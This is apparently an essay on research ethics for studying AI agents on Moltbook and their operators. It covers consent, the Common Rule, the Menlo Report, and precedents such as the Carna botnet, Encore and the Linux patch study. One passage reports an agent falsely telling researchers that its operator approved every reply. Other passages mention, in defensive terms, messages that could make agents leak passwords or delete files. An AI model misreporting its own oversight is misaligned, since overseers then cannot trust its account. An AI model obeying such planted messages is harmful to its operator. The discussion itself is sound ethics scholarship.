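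HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services, defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher does at least one of the following:

- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses it
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information

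Interaction includes any communication between the researcher and the person. Intervention includes manipulating the person's environment for research purposes. Information is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whom it concerns. It is private if it describes behaviour in a setting where the person could reasonably expect not to be watched or recorded. It is also private if the person provided it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to become public. The regulation gives a medical record as an example (45 CFR 46.102, 2020).

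Ordinary posts on X are not private in either sense, because people write them for others to read. An agent's post about its operator's illness is harder to classify. If the operator mentioned the illness only to get help with appointments, the information could be private under the definition even though anyone can read it. But the operator also gave the agent access to personal information and connected it to a public forum, so an ethics board might decide that the operator could not reasonably expect privacy.

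Even when a study has human subjects, it may be exempt from most of the Common Rule's requirements, including consent. The relevant exemption, the fourth, covers secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose. A study qualifies if the information is publicly available, or if the researcher records it in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone, doesn't contact the people concerned and doesn't try to re-identify them.

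### Counting posts, profiling operators and messaging an agent

A study that counts Moltbook posts per day needs only the time of each post. If the researcher keeps nothing else, the data contain no information about operators, so the operators are not human subjects. Researchers usually download much more. The archive that Gautam and colleagues published contains the full text of posts and many owners' X handles, so anyone who downloads all of it to count posts also obtains statements about identifiable people's jobs and health. The definition of a human subject covers obtaining such information as well as analysing it. The count would then arguably involve human subjects, though it would probably be exempt because the data are public. Researchers could avoid the problem by not downloading the text and handles.

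Luo and colleagues' study is a clearer case. It found that 34.6% of agents disclosed personal information about their operators. The team contacted nobody, but it linked each agent to a living person's X account, so the information was identifiable. Some of the disclosures were probably also private in the regulation's sense, so the operators were probably human subjects. The exemption for public data would cover the disclosures.

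The exemption less clearly covers the political scores that the team had a language model assign to operators. The model based the scores on public posts, but the scores did not exist until it produced them. The definition of a human subject includes people about whom a researcher *generates* identifiable private information, while the exemption covers information that is already available. A guess based on public posts is arguably not private, but an ethics board still has good reason to examine such scores, because a political label can harm someone even if every post behind it was harmless.

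Suppose a researcher replies to an agent's post and asks what its operator does for a living. If the agent answers on its own, the researcher has communicated only with software. If the operator sees the question and types the answer, the researcher has interacted with a person, though the reply may look the same. Even an automatic answer could contain private information about an identifiable operator. The exemption for secondary research wouldn't apply, because the researcher's question produced the answer. Another exemption covers surveys and interviews, but it is hard to call this an interview with the operator, who may not know it happened. The study would probably need full review.

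If a researcher asks an agent about programming languages, the reply might contain nothing about the operator, and unless the operator wrote it, there would probably be no human subject. But a message can also change what an agent does next, and an assistant that runs on someone's computer and handles their email is arguably part of their environment. If so, the message could count as an intervention even if the reply was trivial.

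### What an exemption leaves open

A study can be exempt and still harm people. The exemption for public data depends on whether the information is publicly available, not on whether it could harm the person it describes. By contrast, one way to qualify for the exemption for surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour is to show that disclosing the answers wouldn't reasonably expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. A post about an operator's debts could easily fail that test and still count as publicly available.

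Duke University Health System closes part of this gap with its own rules. Its board checks that every exempt study involves no more than minimal risk, selects participants fairly and protects their privacy. Researchers may not decide for themselves that their work is exempt. Duke also denies the secondary research exemption to databases that keep identifiers, so a Duke team that wanted to archive Moltbook posts with owners' X handles would have to submit a regular application.

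Data can also become easier to identify over time. The Common Rule requires federal departments to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" at least every four years, with advice from experts in data matching. Four years is a long time at the current rate of progress in AI. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* already warns that AI systems can re-identify data that researchers thought they had anonymized.

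Universities have published several guides to AI in research this year, but none seems to cover studying agents that act for other people. The University of Michigan lists agentic AI among the tools a research team might use, and its application form has included questions about such tools since May 2026. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *AI in Human Subjects Research* presents a consent guide for researchers planning to use AI in their studies. At Emory University, Huang (2026) told study teams in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* that institutions' approaches to reviewing AI studies were still evolving.

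The closest rule is at NC State University, whose ethics board regulates studies in which the researchers' AI analyses identifiable data about a participant or generates information about one. That would cover a model that scores operators' politics, but only if the board already considered the operators participants. For now, researchers may get more help from the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research, than from guidance on AI.

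### What Moltbook papers say about their own ethics

Four teams described similar data differently. Gautam et al. and Feng et al. released large datasets. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, measured how often agents tell one another to do things and how others respond. Price, AlMuhanna et al. (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, mapped the network of agents during Moltbook's first twelve days.

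| Study | Position on the people involved | Data that can concern operators |
|---|---|---|
| Gautam and colleagues | no human subjects, so no ethics-board approval needed | text of posts, owners' X handles |
| Manik and Wang | no personal data collected | text of posts |
| Feng and colleagues | usual protections do not directly apply, though many agents have linked X accounts | text of posts, X details for the owners of 52,344 agents |
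| Price and colleagues | operators not discussed | text of posts |

The definition of a human subject concerns the person the information is about, even if someone else wrote it, as when a doctor writes notes about a patient. Data written only by agents could therefore still involve human subjects, contrary to Gautam and colleagues' reasoning that the Moltbook data involve none because only agents could post there. Their premise is also false, since people could post through the API.

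The same ethics statement concedes that operators may not have expected or agreed to have their agents' posts archived. It defends the practice by comparing it to archiving public social media posts, which is standard in computational social science. But researchers who archive people's posts are collecting data about people, so the comparison undermines the claim that no people are involved, even though it supports an exemption for public data.

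Manik and Wang say they collected no personal data because the agents' identities are artificial. But some of the 39,026 posts they studied, from an early snapshot of Gautam and colleagues' archive, almost certainly disclose facts about operators, since agents often did so in the same period. However, Manik and Wang report only aggregate results and single out no agents, which protects operators much better than an accurate ethics statement would have.

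The ethics statement by Price and colleagues covers public access, limits on the load their crawler put on the server, and the fact that they bypassed no access controls, all of which are obligations to the platform. They also say that public data cannot establish whether a person, an agent or a script ran an account. They should have considered this in the ethics statement, because it means some of the posts could be people's own words. They open the paper with a quotation from a post, followed by the agent's name and the post's identifier. The post is harmless, but quoting a more personal one this way would lead readers straight to its operator.

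Li's timing study shows how easily research on agents comes to include their operators. To find out whether posts came from software or people, Li used operators' X profiles as one source of evidence. The follower data were public and the results were aggregate, so the risk was low. But anyone who studies how humans direct agents is studying what those humans did, and so can't claim that the research isn't about them.

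### Should researchers have to ask?

One argument against requiring consent is that the posts are public and other people can use them without permission. The Common Rule doesn't count journalism or biography about specific people as research, so a reporter can name an operator and describe their illness without ethics board review. It would be odd if a researcher needed every operator's consent to publish an average over 10,000 agents.

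Asking every operator for consent would also be impracticable. In August 2026, four people working on the University of Chicago study *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* contacted operators for a survey and reached 285 in 19 days. At that rate, contacting the owners of all 176,572 agents with a listed X account would take about 32 years. Automated messages would be faster, but sending them to so many strangers would be spamming.

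Asking operators for consent also intrudes on their privacy, because researchers have to work out who they are and how to reach them. A team that only wants to count posts would have to compile a contact list of people it otherwise had no reason to identify, and that list could put operators at more risk than the study.

Counting posts, by contrast, carries a risk well below the Common Rule's threshold for minimal risk, which is harm or discomfort no more likely or severe than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. For research that isn't exempt, a review board can waive consent only if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver.

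Operators who consent to a study may differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 operators run spam accounts, and 5% of those 100 consent, compared with 30% of the others. The sample would contain 5 spammers and 270 other operators, so the estimated share of operators running spam accounts would be 1.8%, when the true figure is 10%. Inviting more operators would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Any study of spam that relied on volunteers would face this problem.

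All of these arguments are much weaker when a study singles people out. A team that wants to quote twelve agents has to contact only twelve operators, which might take an afternoon. Selection bias hardly matters, because illustrative quotations aren't meant to be a representative sample. The risk may no longer be minimal, since about 97% of agents have an X handle on their profile that leads to a person. The operator also may not have foreseen what the agent would disclose.

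Some operators also have reason to want a say because their agent is a kind of personal proxy. Even a post without any private facts can reflect its operator's reading, beliefs and conversations. In the Chicago survey, 71.7% of operators had supplied material of their own, given the agent a persona, or both. One man interviewed for the study had developed his agent through long conversations about books, culture and his own life. The agent described its voice as something the two of them had worked out over months. Publishing a character analysis of that agent would come close to publishing one of him.

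But another interviewee used his agent for promotion and said he didn't much care what it wrote, as long as it earned karma and wasn't flagged as spam. His agent was closer to an advertisement than a proxy. Researchers can't reliably tell from the posts which kind of agent they are studying, so they should be careful with close readings of individual agents, but this uncertainty isn't a reason to require consent for every dataset.

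Researchers should therefore ask for consent before they question an operator, directly or through the agent, and before they publish personal details or a profile that readers could trace to someone. They don't need consent to count posts or report aggregate results. The hardest case is linking thousands of agents to their operators. Luo and colleagues could hardly have obtained consent from 10,659 people, and most of the risk lay in what they stored and published. An ethics board could address that risk by requiring a team to delete the handles after matching and keep individual scores private.

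### The Chicago study

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (September 2026) combines a large, passively collected dataset with a small number of people who agreed to take part. The researchers merged two of their own crawls with Gautam and colleagues' archive to get 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents, from Moltbook's launch to 15 June. If a post had disappeared from the site by June, they kept any text that an earlier crawl had saved.

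They were looking for semantic collapse, a gradual narrowing of what AI systems write. They measured the distance between the texts' embeddings, which is 0 for identical texts and about 0.89 for two unrelated posts by different Reddit users. They measured an agent's variety as the average distance between all pairs of texts it wrote in a week, and its distinctiveness by the distance from each text to the five most similar texts by other agents that week.

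Agents active for at least eight weeks had an average variety of 0.49, compared with 0.79 for similar Reddit users. Among agents with at least four weeks of data, variety fell by about 0.013 a week over the first four weeks, or roughly 0.04 in total. Older agents were also less varied than newer ones in the same calendar week, so a site-wide change doesn't explain the decline.

The evidence that agents became more like one another is much weaker. Distinctiveness fell by only 0.0024 a week over the same period. Over their full histories, 14% of agents became significantly more distinctive and 8% significantly less so, although gaps in the data after April may have affected these figures. "Collapse" is a strong word for this, because the average agent repeated itself more as it got older but most did not clearly converge on the rest.

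The analysis covers 30,076 agents with at least ten texts and regular timing, which the researchers took as a sign that the agents ran on their own. A scripted advertisement would pass this filter just as easily, as it would Li's test. The median variety in an agent's first week was 0.17 among these agents and 0.31 across the whole dataset, so the filter may well have favoured repetitive scripts.

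The University of Chicago's ethics board approved all procedures. The X handle on an agent's profile is the only public link to its operator, so the researchers looked up 1,494 handles through X's interface, for about $15. They collected profile details but no posts. Of these accounts, 213 no longer existed under that name. Five profiles contained an email address, and 357 linked to a personal website or a page of links.

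A program then visited those websites to look for contact details. It identified itself as a research tool, gave a contact address, and read at most four pages per site. It also obeyed robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may read on a site, so it skipped 116 of the 357 sites. The search found usable email addresses for 58 agents. For another 1,180, the only way to make contact was a direct message on X, and for 256 there was no way to make contact.

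| Stage | Agents left | Why the number fell |
|---|---|---|
| All agents in the merged data | 181,946 | |
| Active in at least four weeks, and recently | 1,595 | most agents soon stop posting |
| Linked X account and enough data | 1,494 | missing handle or too few texts |
| More distinctive than the typical agent | 845 | the survey's design |
| Working contact route | 701 | closed or unreachable accounts |
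| Invited by 1 September | 285 | the team's time |
| Valid responses | 53 | no reply, refusal or exclusion |

(The last step doesn't quite add up. Sixty people confirmed that they owned the agent, and the exclusions the researchers list would leave 55. They also give the payment as $5 in one place and $3.50 in another.)

Operators consented to the survey, and the researchers asked them separately for permission to link their answers to their agent's public record. Each invitation carried a code, so the file used for analysis didn't need to contain the operator's handle. The researchers did not ask operators before analysing their agents' posts or looking up the operators' profiles. This division seems sensible, because the researchers could not have invited operators without finding them first, and they used the contact details only for invitations.

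### What asking added and what it cost

Of the survey's 53 respondents, 50 (about 94%) had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds made changes at least once a week. Public data can't show how often operators intervene. These interventions matter for every study that attributes a change in an agent's posts to the agent. For example, Feng and colleagues found that agents' posts moved away from their stated personas after a successful post, but some of the operators may have edited their agents.

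Operators of agents with more varied output did not intervene noticeably more often. In their most recent change, 39.4% altered the model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 5.9% of operators whose agents were less varied. Those operators more often changed the agent's memory or stored context.

The researchers also interviewed 11 operators, recruited separately from the survey. Six interviews took place by video, four by email and one by both. The operators explained motives that would have been very hard to infer from posts. One man whose agent kept responding to the same subject, food affordability, broadened its remit to finance. Another valued consistency and didn't want surprises. The operators of the most varied agents tended to say they cared about originality for its own sake.

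At the end of each interview, the researchers asked the operator to pass four questions to the agent and return its answers unedited. The questions were about what the agent posted, how its operator shaped the posts, how it influenced its operator, and what a future version of itself should remember. Six operators sent back answers. This is a good way to question someone else's agent because the operator sees the questions first and can refuse.

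It also exposed a serious error. One agent wrote that it could not post replies on Moltbook or X without its operator's approval, and that this approval made its agency possible. The operator told the researchers that there was no approval step and that the agent posted automatically every three hours. A researcher who had messaged only the agent would probably have recorded a human check on every reply. The error also shows why researchers can't rely on an agent to say whether its operator consents to a study.

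The resulting sample was narrow, but consent caused only part of that. By far the largest drop in the table, from 181,946 agents to 1,595, came from requiring a long and recent history. A passive study of long-term change would lose most of the same agents. The researchers also chose to survey only distinctive agents, and they ran out of time before contacting everyone they could reach. The losses from asking operators were mainly the 144 who had no contact route and the 232 who were invited but gave no valid response.

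Those 232 could still change the results a great deal. The share of all 285 who had ever changed their agent's setup would be 17.5% if none of the 232 had done so and 98.9% if all of them had. The true share is probably much closer to the upper figure, since people with such active agents are likely to adjust them. But the 94% figure can't be applied to Moltbook as a whole, because the researchers drew their invitations from a list of unusually active agents. The median agent on that list produced 43 posts and comments a week and was active for eight weeks, compared with four a week and one week for the median agent in the full data.

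The interviewees were even less typical. All 11 were men, and eight worked in technology. The researchers had told several that their agents had attracted attention for being distinctive, which may have encouraged them to talk about originality. In the survey, 68.6% of the 35 operators with more varied agents named originality as one of their main criteria, compared with 38.9% of the other 18. That difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and originality was one of nine qualities on the list.

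The researchers also missed a chance to learn which posts came from operators. They acknowledge that operators may have drafted or edited some posts, and that the study did not measure this. The 53 respondents had already agreed to answer questions about a particular agent over a fixed period. The researchers could have shown each respondent a sample of that agent's posts and asked which ones the respondent had written or requested. This could have started a set of posts of known origin, which timing tests lack.

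## What internet measurement learned about research without consent

Internet measurement is the branch of computer science that studies the internet by probing it, for example to find out which addresses respond or which websites a government blocks. The machines it probes belong to other people, and researchers can't ask millions of owners for permission first. They have argued for more than a decade about when they may probe without it, often after a project had upset people. Agents raise a similar problem because they also run on machines owned by people the researcher has never met.

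### The Menlo Report

The field's best-known ethical guide is *The Menlo Report* (2012), which a group of computer scientists, lawyers and US officials wrote with funding from the Department of Homeland Security. David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally were the lead authors. The report builds on the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles for medical and behavioural research that also underlies the Common Rule, and adds a fourth principle to Belmont's three. The last column of the table below shows how each principle applies to agents.

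| Principle | What it asks of researchers | Applied to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | obtain informed consent, and consider people who are affected without being studied | a car dealer whose emails an agent quotes has interests too |
| Beneficence | weigh harms and benefits for everyone affected, and plan for things going wrong | report how many agents leak health information without reprinting the leaks |
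| Justice | choose subjects fairly, and don't target a group because it is convenient | Moltbook's operators attract most of the research largely because the site's data are easy to get |
| Respect for law and public interest | check the law, be open about methods, be accountable | publish a contact address and answer complaints |

Under the Common Rule, a researcher first asks whether a study has human subjects. The Menlo group thought this question misled computer scientists, who can harm people without collecting any data about them. It proposed asking instead whether an activity could harm humans, including through systems they depend on. Its examples include medical devices, computers infected with malware, and avatars in virtual worlds.

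An agent with access to its operator's email belongs on that list. If a researcher's message leads it to delete a folder, the operator loses the folder whether or not the researcher recorded anything about them. The group also noted that manipulating someone's computing devices could count as an "intervention" under the Common Rule, and some messages to agents might manipulate devices in this way.

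The group did not think researchers always need consent. It gave the example of a study of traffic on a major internet link, where nobody could identify and ask the millions of users. An ethics board that waives consent in such a case often requires the researchers to notify people afterwards and delete their data on request. A network or platform may also be able to consent for its customers when the risk is minimal. On that basis, Meta could perhaps approve a count of Moltbook posts, but not a study of operators' illnesses.

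EPIC (2012), a privacy organisation, objected that the Menlo Report's principles were non-binding and unenforceable, and urged the Department of Homeland Security to follow existing privacy law. The Menlo group did avoid recommending any means of enforcement. EPIC's concern seems at least partly justified in practice. In interviews for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), some researchers cited the Menlo Report as a baseline, but most relied on their own reasoning, the documentation of their tools and what their peers considered acceptable. Public controversies have considerably shaped those views.

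### The Carna botnet

When the Menlo Report came out in August 2012, an anonymous researcher was scanning the entire internet from other people's devices. *Internet Census 2012*, the researcher's account, traces the project to a joke about trying the username and password "root" on random addresses. Several hundred thousand devices accepted this or another obvious login. The researcher put a small program on about 420,000 of them, mostly home routers and set-top boxes, and used them to scan for more. The researcher named this botnet, or network of hijacked machines, Carna. Over three months in mid-2012, it sent about 4 trillion probes to identify the software running at each address.

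The researcher tried not to cause trouble. The program ran at the lowest priority, disappeared when a device restarted, and included a text file with a contact address. It ignored the devices' traffic and avoided rare types of hardware, some of which might have been controlling industrial equipment. But when a malicious botnet called Aidra began taking over the same devices, the researcher disabled remote logins on them until the next restart. That probably protected the owners, but it would also have locked out anyone who used those logins legitimately.

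The owners bore most of the risk. If the program had crashed a router, a household would have lost its connection without knowing why. The researcher withheld the botnet's code to prevent abuse but published all the scan results, which showed attackers where to find poorly secured machines. The account mentions no ethics board and gives fun as the main motive.

The security company Rapid7 accepted in *Internet Census 2012 Thoughts* (2013) that the researcher had good intentions. But Rapid7's Mark Schloesser told SecurityWeek that collecting data this way was highly illegal in most countries. The researcher's account had already defended Carna as using the devices in the least invasive way possible. The owners couldn't assess that claim because they didn't know their devices were involved.

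CAIDA, a research centre in San Diego that monitors a large block of unused internet addresses, confirmed that the scans had taken place. The number of probes reaching those addresses rose and fell in line with Carna's logs. But the logs also listed many of the unused addresses as active. The researcher had noticed similar errors and traced them to proxies and firewalls that intercepted some of the probes. Hijacking devices allowed the researcher to scan on an enormous scale, but over network connections the researcher knew little about.

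The Carna botnet may not have been necessary either. In August 2013, five months after Carna's results appeared, a team at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a tool that could check one port on every address from a single computer in under 45 minutes. (A port is a numbered channel for one type of traffic, such as web pages.) At that speed, checking all 742 ports that Carna probed would take about 23 days. ZMap only detects whether a port is open, while Carna also tried to identify the software behind it. But researchers could now do most of what Carna did from their own machine, under their own name, and stop scanning anyone who objected.

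### Encore

*Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) also used strangers' machines, but without breaking into them. Website owners added one line of code to a page. The code made visitors' browsers fetch something small, such as an icon, from another site and report whether it had loaded. If the icon regularly failed to load in one country but loaded elsewhere, that country was probably blocking the site. At least 17 website owners installed the code, and Encore collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries.

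The visitors bore the risk, because to anyone monitoring the network it would look as if a visitor in Iran had tried to open a banned website. Yet Georgia Tech's ethics board concluded in informal discussions that Encore was not human subjects research, and later formally declined to review it. Princeton's board reached the same conclusion after Feamster moved there.

The project's timeline shows that the boards' decisions did little to limit that risk. Encore began measuring from real visitors' browsers in March 2014 with a list of more than 300 web addresses. Burnett and Feamster first discussed its ethics with a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute on 18 March, around the time collection began. They restricted the list to a few sites on 5 May because of ethical concerns, and the published paper reports results only for Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Browsers contact these three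 sites routinely because many pages contain their buttons and videos. The restriction therefore made later measurements much safer, but it did not protect the visitors whose browsers had already been used.

The committee of SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, accepted the paper but printed a statement above it declining to endorse the experiments. It would have rejected the paper without review if the researchers had not consulted their ethics boards. It also proposed that in future nobody should expose users to an appreciable risk of substantial harm without informed consent. One of the committee's objections, according to Narayanan and Zevenbergen's *No Encore for Encore?*, was that most people living under censorship would probably refuse to take part if asked. This makes the impracticality of asking a much weaker excuse for not getting consent.

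Burnett and Feamster replied that explaining the technique in dozens of languages was impractical and would drastically reduce the scale of the measurements. They argued that consent doesn't lower the risk and may raise it, because a visitor who agreed can no longer plausibly deny knowing about the request. They also noted that advertising scripts already make browsers contact sites that users never chose. Narayanan and Zevenbergen answered that deniability offers little protection in a country without fair trials, and that academics shouldn't adopt advertisers' standards.

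The argument about scale is weaker than it looks for the three sites in the published paper. Burnett and Feamster assumed that an unblocked site loads at least 70% of the time, and flagged a site as blocked if the number of failures had a probability of 5% or less under that assumption. A completely blocked site that loads elsewhere therefore needs only three failed measurements, since 0.3³ is 2.7%. Researchers would want more than three in case of a faulty connection, but a few dozen volunteers in each country might have been enough. Encore's scale would matter more for detecting partial or local blocking, or for testing obscure sites, which were the most dangerous to test without consent.

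Narayanan and Zevenbergen also discuss a test proposed by the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel, under which an experiment isn't human subjects research if it would still be useful had a random process generated the data instead of a person. Encore would work well if robots visited the websites, so by this test it arguably isn't research on humans, even though humans could go to prison because of it. Luo and colleagues' comparison of agents with their operators clearly is research on humans, because it would be pointless without the operators. But an experiment that tricked agents into deleting files wouldn't be, because the experimenter would learn just as much if nobody owned the files.

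A researcher could easily repeat Encore's design with agents by posting a message on Moltbook that asks every agent to test something and reply with the result. Each operator would pay for their agent's work and bear the consequences if it contacted a site it shouldn't.

### Deceiving Linux maintainers and website owners

The other two precedents involved deception. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip vulnerabilities into Linux, the open-source system that runs most of the world's servers. They used invented names to email maintainers a handful of patches that appeared to fix small bugs but were meant to introduce worse ones. If a maintainer approved a patch, the researchers planned to reveal the flaw before anyone added the patch to the code.

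The maintainers lost time and had reason to feel tricked, and a mistake could have put a vulnerability on millions of machines. Wu and Lu approached their ethics board only after people criticised a summary of the paper, and the board decided that the work was not human research. The two argued that they were studying the patching process, not individuals, and that the test would not have worked if maintainers had known to watch for bad patches. Critics replied that the process consisted of people making decisions.

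In April 2021, a maintainer accused another member of Lu's group of sending more bad patches and banned the university from contributing to Linux. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. Kernel developers then rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university and found 39 that needed correcting. They also confirmed that maintainers had rejected or ignored every faulty patch in the experiment, so it had not harmed the code, but dozens of developers had spent days checking. Wu and Lu could have asked a few senior figures in the project for permission in confidence, as companies do when they test their own staff with fake phishing emails. The reviewers would still not have known about the test, but someone responsible for their work could have refused or stopped it.

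Later in 2021, researchers at Princeton and at Radboud University in the Netherlands emailed website operators under invented names to ask how they handled requests under European and Californian privacy law. Some of the emails cited the Californian statute and said the sender expected an answer within 45 days. Many recipients ran small sites that the law didn't cover. Some thought the email was the first step towards a lawsuit, and some consulted lawyers.

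Princeton's ethics board had decided that the study, which emailed websites questions about their practices, was not human subjects research. Critics pointed out that people had to read those emails. Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, said the team had not intended to threaten anyone. He apologised in December 2021, ended the study, told recipients to ignore the emails and promised to delete the replies.

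Ethics boards considered three of the four precedents and concluded each time that no human subjects were involved. They may have interpreted the Common Rule correctly, but that was little help to the people who were worried or deceived. This is why the Menlo group wanted researchers to start by considering possible harm.

A similar email to an agent could cause new problems. The agent might alarm its operator with a summary that mentions only the legal deadline. It might also reply in a company's name with a privacy policy it made up, which the researcher would then record as the company's practice.

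### What conferences now require

Most research of this kind never goes through full ethics board review, so the committees that select conference papers have become a second check. The two most relevant conferences for internet measurement and security have recently diverged in how they review ethics.

USENIX Security required every submission to its 2026 conference to include a stakeholder-based ethics analysis, as *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains. Authors had to list everyone the work could affect, including people who were not its subjects, and consider how it might harm or benefit them. In its preliminary rules for 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. It expects established methods to need little analysis and wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on new or substantial risks. Reviewers still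 assess the ethics of every paper and can reject a paper on those grounds.

USENIX Security still requires an appendix on sharing code and data. A team can explain there that it is withholding data because releasing it could harm the people studied, but a hurried team may publish a full archive of agents' posts and write nothing about the agents' operators.

The 2026 ACM Internet Measurement Conference (IMC) required an ethics section in every paper, though a single sentence stating that the work raises no ethical issues could be enough. Researchers had to obtain ethics board approval or an exemption before starting any work with human subjects. They also had to submit a copy of the form they had used, so that the committee could see what the board knew when it decided. The committee reserved the right to reach its own conclusion, even when a board had found that the work involved no human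 subjects.

Narayanan and Zevenbergen point out that a conference committee sees a study only after it has been done, so it can reject a harmful experiment but not prevent it. The risk of rejection may deter some researchers, but not those who never intended to submit to a conference. The creator of the Carna botnet, for example, published the results on a website.

### Applying the working norms to agents

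People who scan the internet now generally identify themselves, limit how fast they send requests, exclude anyone who opts out, collect only the data they need, and report security flaws before publishing them. Together with a stakeholder analysis, these norms let researchers study strangers' machines without causing much harm, but all of them are harder to apply to agents.

An internet scanner typically runs from an address whose name or web page explains the study, so a network administrator who notices the traffic can look it up. A crawler can identify itself to Moltbook in the same way, but the agents' operators never see Moltbook's server logs. A researcher who messages agents can begin with a disclosure, but an agent may not pass it on to its operator, and the disclosure may change the behaviour under study, as it did when peralice told Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark. Researchers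 should still disclose the study when they make contact, and treat the answers as coming from agents that have been told they are in a study. They can also include a link for the operator, though a cautious agent may reasonably treat a stranger's link as an attack.

**Limiting requests.** This norm works well for crawling, because the server bears the load and Moltbook publishes its limits. It works less well for messages, because a single request to Moltbook's server can create costs for many agents' operators. Suppose 10,000 agents read a post of 1,000 tokens, the units in which model providers charge for text. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, this costs their operators $30 in total, or 0.3 cents per agent. If the post asks agents to research something, each might spend thousands of times as much. A researcher should therefore limit the work each message creates as well as the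 number of messages.

Opting out of an internet scan is fairly simple. A network's administrator sends the researcher a list of addresses to leave alone, and the researcher can check who is responsible for them. A notice on Moltbook would mostly reach agents. Suppose half of the agents read it, a tenth of those mention it to their operators, and half of those operators pay attention. The notice would then reach 2.5% of operators, so a lack of objections would be almost no evidence of what the rest want. These shares are invented, but the real figure could be lower. In data from Moltbook's first twelve days, Price and colleagues found a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last recorded action, so many agents would be gone before a notice appeared.

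It is also unclear whether an agent's refusal should count or only its operator's. An agent might opt out without asking its operator, or because it followed an instruction in another agent's post. If cautious models refuse more often than reckless ones, removing every agent that refuses would leave a sample that looks more reckless than the population. A reasonable compromise is to stop quoting or closely analysing any agent that objects, but to keep it in the overall counts unless its operator asks for full removal. The operator can prove ownership by sending a private message from the X account used to claim the agent. Moltbook could forward notices to operators who have verified an email address, much as the Menlo group suggested contacting service providers when researchers can't reach individuals.

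**Minimising data.** Encore's researchers could reduce the risk by testing fewer sites, and a port scanner can record whether a port is open and discard everything else. Studies of agents often need the text itself, and any sentence of it can contain personal details. Researchers can still leave out what their analysis doesn't use. Price and colleagues print the names of the ten most connected agents, although labels such as "agent 1" would have supported the same findings about the network. Labels would have made it harder for other researchers to check individual cases, but the team could share the names on request.

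Sample size matters too. Narayanan and Zevenbergen point out that medical researchers try to use as few people as they need, while computer scientists admire methods that scale. Most Moltbook studies collect everything the API returns. A random sample of 10,000 posts would estimate the share of posts with some feature to within about one percentage point, 95% of the time. A study of who replies to whom needs nearly complete data, but many other studies don't.

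**Disclosing flaws.** Wiz reported Moltbook's open database to one maintainer, who fixed it within hours. But if a researcher finds a sentence that makes OpenClaw agents reveal passwords, nobody may be able to fix the flaw for everyone. The cause could lie in the model, OpenClaw, a skill or one operator's settings, and thousands of operators would have to update their own installations. The researcher should tell the model provider and OpenClaw's developers first, and keep the exact sentence out of the paper for as long as it works. The researcher should not post a warning on Moltbook, because agents could read the sentence there and follow it.

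A stakeholder analysis for a study of agents should include the operator, the companies involved, bystanders, and other operators whose agents might read a researcher's messages. It is most useful before the study begins, while researchers can still change the design. A team planning to message agents might notice, for example, that an agent could forward its questions to the operator's colleagues. But the analysis is limited by what the researchers can imagine. Wu and Lu might have listed the Linux kernel maintainers and still not foreseen that their experiment would lead to a review of years of other people's work.

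### Using data from an exposed database

The Moltbook database that Wiz found unsecured included a table of owners and private conversations. Researchers could use the table to see which agents share an operator, and the conversations to study how agents write without a public audience. If a copy turned up online, they would have to decide whether to use it.

Boustead and Herr, in *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, argue that researchers should consider how the data first became public. Wiz reported the fault and published only totals and redacted examples, so anyone offering a full copy of the data would have taken it without permission or got it from someone who had. Easy access didn't make it acceptable to enter Carna's routers, and the same reasoning applies to this data, which took little skill to reach.

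The main argument for using leaked data is that the harm has already happened, while the knowledge could still do some good. Narayanan and Zevenbergen mention one of the strongest cases, in which activists leaked 600 gigabytes of logs from internet filters in Syria and researchers used them to study the country's censorship. The Syrian government would never have agreed to publish the logs. But such logs can also reveal what ordinary people tried to read, so even in this case researchers had to protect the people in the data.

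The case for using a copy of Moltbook's database is much weaker. Meta could answer the question about shared operators by publishing how many owners have one agent, how many have two, and so on, without naming anyone. Researchers should ask for that first. The private conversations have no such substitute, but some contained working credentials, and operators had even less reason to expect strangers to read them than to read public posts. A leak also might not qualify for the exemption for public data. The Menlo group warned that an ethics board may not treat identifiable data as public just because anyone can obtain it.

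Citing the totals that Wiz published doesn't raise the same concerns. The figure of about 17,000 owners identifies nobody, and repeating it gives no one further access to the data. It also came from a company that reported the problem promptly, so using it doesn't reward a theft.

A leaked copy would be unreliable as well. Outsiders could change Moltbook's database while it was open, and whoever passed on a copy could have changed it too. CAIDA could find errors in Carna's logs because it had its own record of the same scans. Researchers could compare the public posts in a leaked copy with their own crawls, but they would have nothing to check the private conversations against.

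## Experiments on other people's agents and communities

A researcher who posts, votes or replies on Moltbook can change what other people's agents do, at their operators' expense and usually without the operators' knowledge. Researchers have experimented on human communities for longer, and those experiments help show how much researchers gain from secrecy and what harm it does.

### What one post can cost an operator

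Each time an agent's software calls the model, it sends the whole session so far, and the operator pays for all of it. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenClaw setup in which the session carries over from one wake-up to the next. The software compresses the session only when it reaches the model's limit, which was 200,000 tokens for several of the models. The cost of a reply therefore depends much more on the length of the existing session than on the length of the post.

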